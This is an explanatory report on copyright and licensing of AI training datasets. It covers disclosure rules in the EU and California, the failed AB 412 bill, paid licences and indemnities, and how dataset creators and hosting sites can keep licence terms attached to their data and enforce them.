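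*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) avoids most copyright problems by using Polish text from before 1918. Its makers trained models from scratch on 3.1 billion words and published the basis for each document's rights status. For 93% of the documents from the Internet Archive, that basis is a statement by the holding library that the work is in the public domain. They also published their rule for excluding documents, lists of what they excluded and a contact for takedown requests. These records would let a copyright owner find and challenge a mistake. However, a model trained without modern text has few commercial uses.

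### Wrong labels in open collections

An openly licensed corpus can still contain works that somebody uploaded under a false licence. The Common Pile team acknowledges this problem and responds mainly by choosing sources carefully. It rejected OpenAlex, a research paper index with unreliable licence data, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. Instead, it hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material under CC BY. For web pages, it checked the 1,000 sites with the most text, because a CC BY mark on a page may apply only to a picture.

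The Dutch corpus includes both rejected sources. OpenAlex papers supply 48 billion of its English tokens, nearly a quarter, and translated YouTube transcripts supply 6.2 billion of its Dutch tokens. A cautious developer would adopt the Dutch team's stricter rule on which licences to accept and the Common Pile team's stricter rule on which licence labels to trust.

The Common Pile team admits that its dataset probably includes some mislabelled works. It also notes that a public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright, and that owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the text in late 2024.

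Checking a random sample would give a better estimate of the remaining errors. If a checker traced n randomly chosen documents to their authors and found no wrong licence, the true error rate would be below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 documents. But Comma's training set has 234 million documents, so even a 1% error rate would mean 2.3 million documents with the wrong licence. Careful selection reduces the number of owners with a claim but does not give the developer a defence against those who remain.

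### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Both duties also apply to providers of open models.

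A provider does not have to publish its copyright policy, so the policy is unlikely to reveal a licence breach. Careful sourcing alone also does not make a good policy. The paper on the Dutch corpus states that explicit consent for the crawled sites immediately meets the requirement, but the requirement covers everything the provider trains on.

The public summary could reveal a breach. In the Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used, so a reader could look up the terms of each. A CC BY-NC dataset in a commercial model's summary would be a good reason to ask questions, though the provider might have a separate licence or rely on an exception. Small datasets are easier to miss because providers can describe a public dataset in general terms if it makes up no more than 3% of the public data of its type, which would cover many fine-tuning sets. The template also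 does not require providers to give each dataset's licence.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post documentation about their training data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) describes this as a high-level summary that includes whether the datasets contain copyrighted, trademarked or patented material. Developers of almost every large model would have to answer yes, since even a CC BY photograph is copyrighted, so the answer does not show whether they follow their licences. A breach would come to light only if the developer also named the dataset.

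### AB 412 and whether anyone could obey it

AB 412 would have let copyright owners ask about particular works. California's Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. The Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August 2026, as LegiScan's *CA AB412* records. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that developers could not comply with California's AB 412. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) pointed out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works and that some owners register software without making the code public, so developers could not check billions of web pages against the register. Mullin also expected large companies to hire compliance teams while small developers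 gave up.

Senators amended the bill a week later, partly to address such concerns. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), the owner of a work would have supplied its registration number, and the developer would have had 30 days to search its own training records in good faith for exact or similar copies. The developer would therefore not have needed a list of every registered work.

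This answers most of Mullin's objection, but a developer might still have had to search for a book or program it had never seen, because the owner did not have to send a copy of the work in a form suitable for training. The owner could have sent a fingerprint of the work instead, which allows a search without supplying usable text. The bill mentioned fingerprints as a search method but did not require owners to provide them.

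Industry groups also warned about penalties. Each day of delay beyond the 30 days would have been a separate violation, with a penalty of $1,000 or the owner's actual loss, whichever was greater. A 60-day delay could have cost $60,000, although a late amendment gave developers another 30 days to correct a violation after a warning. The bill covered only registered works and some old sound recordings, so the groups were wrong to claim that anyone who comments on a web page could become a plaintiff.

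Supporters replied that an artist's only other way to find out is an expensive lawsuit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, stressed in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the bill would not require payment or change copyright law.

AB 412 left a large gap for public datasets because it exempted any model trained only on datasets that a third party offers free of charge, if the developer had disclosed them under existing state law. A firm that met this condition could have trained a product entirely on free non-commercial datasets without having to answer any requests from copyright owners. Where the bill applied, owners would have learned that their work was in the training data, but not which copy the developer used or on what terms.

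### Paid licences and indemnities

A developer can also buy permission. The Dutch project added about 25 billion tokens from news publishers and other partners under separate agreements. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose makers licensed Genios, a commercial collection. Genios supplied 1.3% of the effective tokens in the first phase of training. The makers can publish statistics about the collection but not its text, so outsiders cannot rebuild the full training set.

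A paid agreement can settle questions that public licences leave open. It can state whether the buyer may train a commercial model, publish the weights and keep using the model after the agreement ends. Vague wording can still lead to a dispute, as Alexi's licence for "internal research purposes" did. A seller can license only the rights it holds, so the buyer should ask for a written promise that the seller holds the rights it is licensing.

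A firm that builds on someone else's model can ask the supplier for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the firm's legal costs and damages if it faces copyright claims. The firm should check whether the indemnity covers claims about training data as well as outputs, whether it is capped, and whether fine-tuning the model or switching off a filter cancels it. An indemnity shifts the cost of a breach to the supplier but does not remedy the breach. It is worth only as much as the supplier can pay, and it will not keep a product running if a court orders the supplier to withdraw the model.

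## What can dataset creators and hosting sites do?

Dataset creators can prevent many licence problems by checking which rights they hold, choosing terms that address AI training, and putting those terms in the files before releasing their data. Clear terms won't stop a firm that ignores them or can rely on a copyright exception, so some creators also use contracts, fees or signals to web crawlers.

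### Which rights can a creator grant?

A Creative Commons licence applies only to the licensor's own contributions, as Hollich explains in *Keeping the Internet Human* (2026). Suppose a university laboratory collects 20,000 street photographs and pays students to write captions. It can license the captions if the students have signed over their rights. It can offer the photographs only under the terms each photographer chose, unless it gets further permission.

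A funder may already have limited the choice of licence. ERCIM News reports that the European Commission requires Creative Commons licences as a condition of research grants, and that most researchers choose CC BY. A laboratory should therefore read its grant agreement before it promises contributors that nobody will use their work commercially.

### Choosing terms for training

Creative Commons recommends the most flexible licence that meets the creator's goals. The table matches some common goals to licences.

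| Creator's goal | Possible choice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may train, without conditions | CC0 | Nobody has to credit the dataset |
| People who share the data give credit | CC BY 4.0 | A firm that trains in private owes no credit |
| Adapted versions of the dataset stay open | CC BY-SA 4.0 | The term may not reach trained models |
| No commercial training | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Firms may rely on an exception |
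| Free research, paid products | A research licence and a separate commercial one | A firm may decide it doesn't need to pay |
| No training at all | Not publishing the data | Researchers and the public lose access too |

A creator can't achieve the last goal by writing "CC BY 4.0, no AI training" on the dataset's page. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the organisation's trademark policy doesn't let people present a work as CC-licensed if they add terms that limit the licence's permissions. Creative Commons considered rewriting the licences for AI but decided to build separate tools, partly because its licensors disagree about whether anyone should control uses that copyright doesn't cover.

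The Montreal Data License can express finer distinctions. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a data provider could grant only the research right at first. An AI company could then find out whether the data is useful, but would have to negotiate a paid licence before selling anything built on it. Creators can also forbid users to pass the data on, though this would prevent a firm's outside contractors from working with it. The main drawback is that users and licence-checking software have to interpret each unfamiliar combination of terms.

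### Keeping the terms with the data

If the 20,000 photographs have different licences, one label for the whole dataset will mislead somebody. The laboratory could record its terms like this.

| Part | Terms | Records to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | CC BY 4.0 | The university's copyright notice |
| 12,000 photographs | CC BY 4.0 | Title, author, source and licence of each |
| 8,000 photographs | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Title, author, source and licence of each |

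Hollich recommends stating those four details for any licensed work. They are most useful in the same file as the captions, so that they are kept if someone copies only some of the rows. The laboratory could also publish the two groups of photographs as separate datasets, each with an accurate label, so that a company could download the first without the second. Labelling a single dataset "other" would also be accurate, but users could not filter searches by its specific terms.

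The download should include the full text of each licence and a notice naming the copyright holder. In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found well-known datasets that lacked one of these. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a set of conversations that people rated, had an MIT label but not the full licence text. OpenAssistant's oasst1, another set of conversations, had the Apache text but named no copyright holder.

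Complete files enable users to comply, but the audit found that nearly all applications still drop the notices. Among 27 applications whose dataset and model both had complete files, 12 kept both notices. That rate is much better, but the group is too small to show whether the files made the difference.

### Four ways to make terms hold

Jewitt and colleagues tell rights holders in their July 2026 study that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". They advise adding contract terms or gated access, which requires users to accept conditions or get approval before downloading the data.

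| Method | Whom it binds | Cost to users | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public licence alone | Anyone who needs copyright permission | Low if the wording is standard | Courts have enforced free software licences, but labels often disappear |
| Agreement before download | People who accept it, and sometimes their employers | Registration, delay and loss of anonymity | Gives the maker a contract claim, but doesn't control copies elsewhere |
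| Paid commercial licence | The buyer | Fees and negotiation | Helps to prove loss, but cannot make a firm buy |
| Machine-readable preference | Nobody by itself, though companies may promise to follow it | None for readers; less data for developers | Major companies have promised support but are still implementing it |

The July study measured how often licence labels survive but did not test whether gating works. ImageNet suggests that gating has a limited effect. ImageNet's makers require users to accept its terms before getting access, yet 208 of the 243 models that the study linked to the main ImageNet dataset had a definite licence of their own. One is ConvNeXt, an image model from Meta with an Apache-2.0 label. A firm that downloads the model never sees ImageNet's terms, although the label doesn't prove that Meta broke its agreement.

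An agreement is more effective when users need a continuing supply of data. Fastcase, for example, was able to stop its daily updates to Alexi during their dispute. The maker of a fixed dataset loses this power after the first download, but still has a list of recipients it can contact if something changes. It can also put a different mark in each copy to help trace leaks.

Offering a commercial licence is the most useful option for creators who own the rights to their data, since it also strengthens their position in court. But a creator who built a dataset from other people's photographs, licensed only for non-commercial use, cannot sell commercial rights to them. A firm may also refuse to pay, as wikiHow found when its licence talks with OpenAI failed.

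### Preferences that crawlers can read

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a common way for websites to refuse AI training. It uses robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Each group of rules normally begins with the name of a crawler, so an operator who wants to refuse training must keep adding names. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes beginning a group with a purpose, such as AI training, instead. One group of rules would then cover every participating company, and the rest of the file would work as before.

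The proposal is not an official standard. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and receives more than 1,000 drafts a year. An IETF working group on AI preferences has adopted two other drafts, one defining terms such as "AI training" and one attaching preferences to robots.txt. The group's members still disagree about uses after training, such as a chatbot that looks up a page to answer a question. Cooper thinks the proposed signal could still become the standard in practice, because the four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

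A promise from four companies doesn't bind other developers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as voluntary and refers to "foundational generative AI training", which may not include later fine-tuning. The preference may have more legal weight in Europe, where it could count as an opt-out from text and data mining. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to following machine-readable preferences.

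The signal helps dataset creators less than it helps website owners. A creator who uploads data to Hugging Face or Kaggle doesn't control that site's robots.txt file. An engineer who downloads a dataset isn't crawling the site, and the downloaded copy doesn't include the file. Creators who collect data from the web could record the preference they found on each page and when they found it. A firm could then exclude pages whose owners had refused training.

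### From CC Signals to a contract

Creative Commons first proposed CC Signals as a set of preferences that AI developers would follow voluntarily. In December 2025, Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) described work with Mozilla on using the signals on the Mozilla Data Collective, a site for sharing datasets. By April 2026, after users objected that preferences without enforcement changed little, Creative Commons had decided that it also needed legally enforceable tools.

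The first tool will be a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, such as dataset downloads. According to *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026), Creative Commons plans to release a test version in early 2027. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and other organisations discussed the design in Chicago in November. There is no evidence yet on whether developers will sign the contract or comply with it.

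A contract may protect an archive's servers better than it protects the works. An archive could require a company to accept conditions before using a fast download service, while still letting individual readers use the website freely. But Creative Commons licences don't allow the archive to add terms that restrict what recipients may do with other people's CC BY articles. The company could therefore pass the articles on under CC BY to someone who never signed the contract.

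### When a dataset is withdrawn

Taking a dataset offline stops new downloads from its maker but leaves existing copies in use. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people. Two of the datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019, but researchers continued to use both through copies and derived datasets. Peng's team also found models that were trained on non-commercial face data but had licences allowing commercial use.

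Books3 provides newer evidence. It went offline in 2023 but was already part of The Pile, which the July 2026 study by Jewitt's group linked to 2,139 applications. Some of these applications use models trained before the withdrawal, which shows how little a withdrawal affects products already built on a dataset. The total therefore doesn't measure how many people downloaded Books3 afterwards.

LAION tried to help users correct their copies. It withdrew its collection of 5.85 billion image links in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 of the links, and information for cleaning derived datasets. Users still had to clean their own copies, and the new version did not change models already trained on the old one.

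BigCode's access terms for The Stack require users to move to the newest version, which leaves out code whose authors have asked for its removal. Users who share the dataset must impose the same terms on recipients. The terms give BigCode a claim against someone who knowingly keeps an old version, but it has no easy way to find out who has done so.

If a creator changes a dataset's licence from CC BY to CC BY-NC, anyone with an earlier copy may keep sharing it under CC BY. The creator should keep the original page online, even if the files are gone, and list the dates, version numbers and both licences there so that users can tell which terms apply to their copy.

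### What hosting sites require and remove

Hugging Face displays the licence that an uploader enters in a dataset's description. According to the February audit, its policy also requires a licence file, but the site doesn't enforce this. Dataset owners there can turn on gated access and approve users automatically or one at a time. GitHub lets people publish projects without a licence and tries to identify any licence from the project's files, though its detector recognises only 49 licences. Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, asks for one licence in a dataset's metadata but accepts "unknown". Its competition organisers can require entrants to accept rules before downloading the data.

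All three sites remove material after valid copyright complaints. American law protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if it acts promptly on such complaints and meets some other conditions. The uploader can dispute a complaint, and the site then normally restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

Takedown notices work well against someone who re-uploads a CC BY-NC dataset for sale or removes the credits from a CC BY one. They are less useful for breaches of contract, because takedown law covers only copyright infringement. The complainant must also own the relevant rights or act for the owner, so a dataset's maker can't normally use a notice to protect other people's photographs. A notice to one site also doesn't affect copies on another.

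Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of a model's training datasets beside the model's own licence, and to warn users when they conflict. For example, an MIT-licensed model trained on a CC BY-SA dataset would trigger a warning. This seems worthwhile as long as the warning describes a possible conflict rather than a breach, since the share-alike term may not apply to the model. Hugging Face could start with the most widely used datasets, because a small number account for most of the missing licences the July study traced.

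Requiring a licence file would take little effort, because a site could insert the standard text when an uploader selects the MIT licence. The February audit cites a study of three software package collections, Maven, NPM and PyPI, which found incomplete licences in only 7% to 15% of packages. Those sites have different users and the study used a different measure, but the results suggest that poor licence records aren't inevitable.

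Mandatory fields can also make labels less accurate. An uploader who doesn't know the terms may choose MIT just to finish the form, and the site would then add an official-looking licence to someone else's data. A better form would ask whether the uploader made the dataset, require a link to the original if they didn't, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. The site could also compare new uploads with existing files and flag any copy whose label is more permissive than the original's.

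### Who benefits from restrictive terms?

Supporters of restrictive terms argue that contributors should be able to share work with students and researchers without also supplying a commercial product. Harris reports that automated access, mostly by commercial AI developers, puts unsustainable demands on the servers of organisations that maintain large collections. Conditions or fees could make those developers contribute to the cost.

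The main objection to restrictions is that they often affect the wrong people. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the ACM, a publisher of computing research, now recommends CC BY-NC-ND, which makes collaboration harder. The same article argues that blocking bots hinders archiving, and that the social network X shut out researchers when it began charging for its data feed. Noble's *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026) defends automated access in general because people use it to find, preserve and analyse public information.

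Licence restrictions may also hurt small firms more than large ones. Benjamin and colleagues made this argument about unclear terms, but it also applies to clear restrictions, because a rich competitor can pay for a licence or collect its own data. Creators could reduce this effect by publishing a price list with lower fees for small firms, which would also save both sides from negotiating each licence.

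Restrictions on commercial use are easiest to defend when the creator owns the material and sells commercial licences, because a small firm can still buy access. They are harder to justify for a dataset of links and pictures from the open web. A non-commercial label on such a dataset gives the photographers no new rights, and it may deter a cautious start-up from using captions that the dataset's maker could have shared freely.
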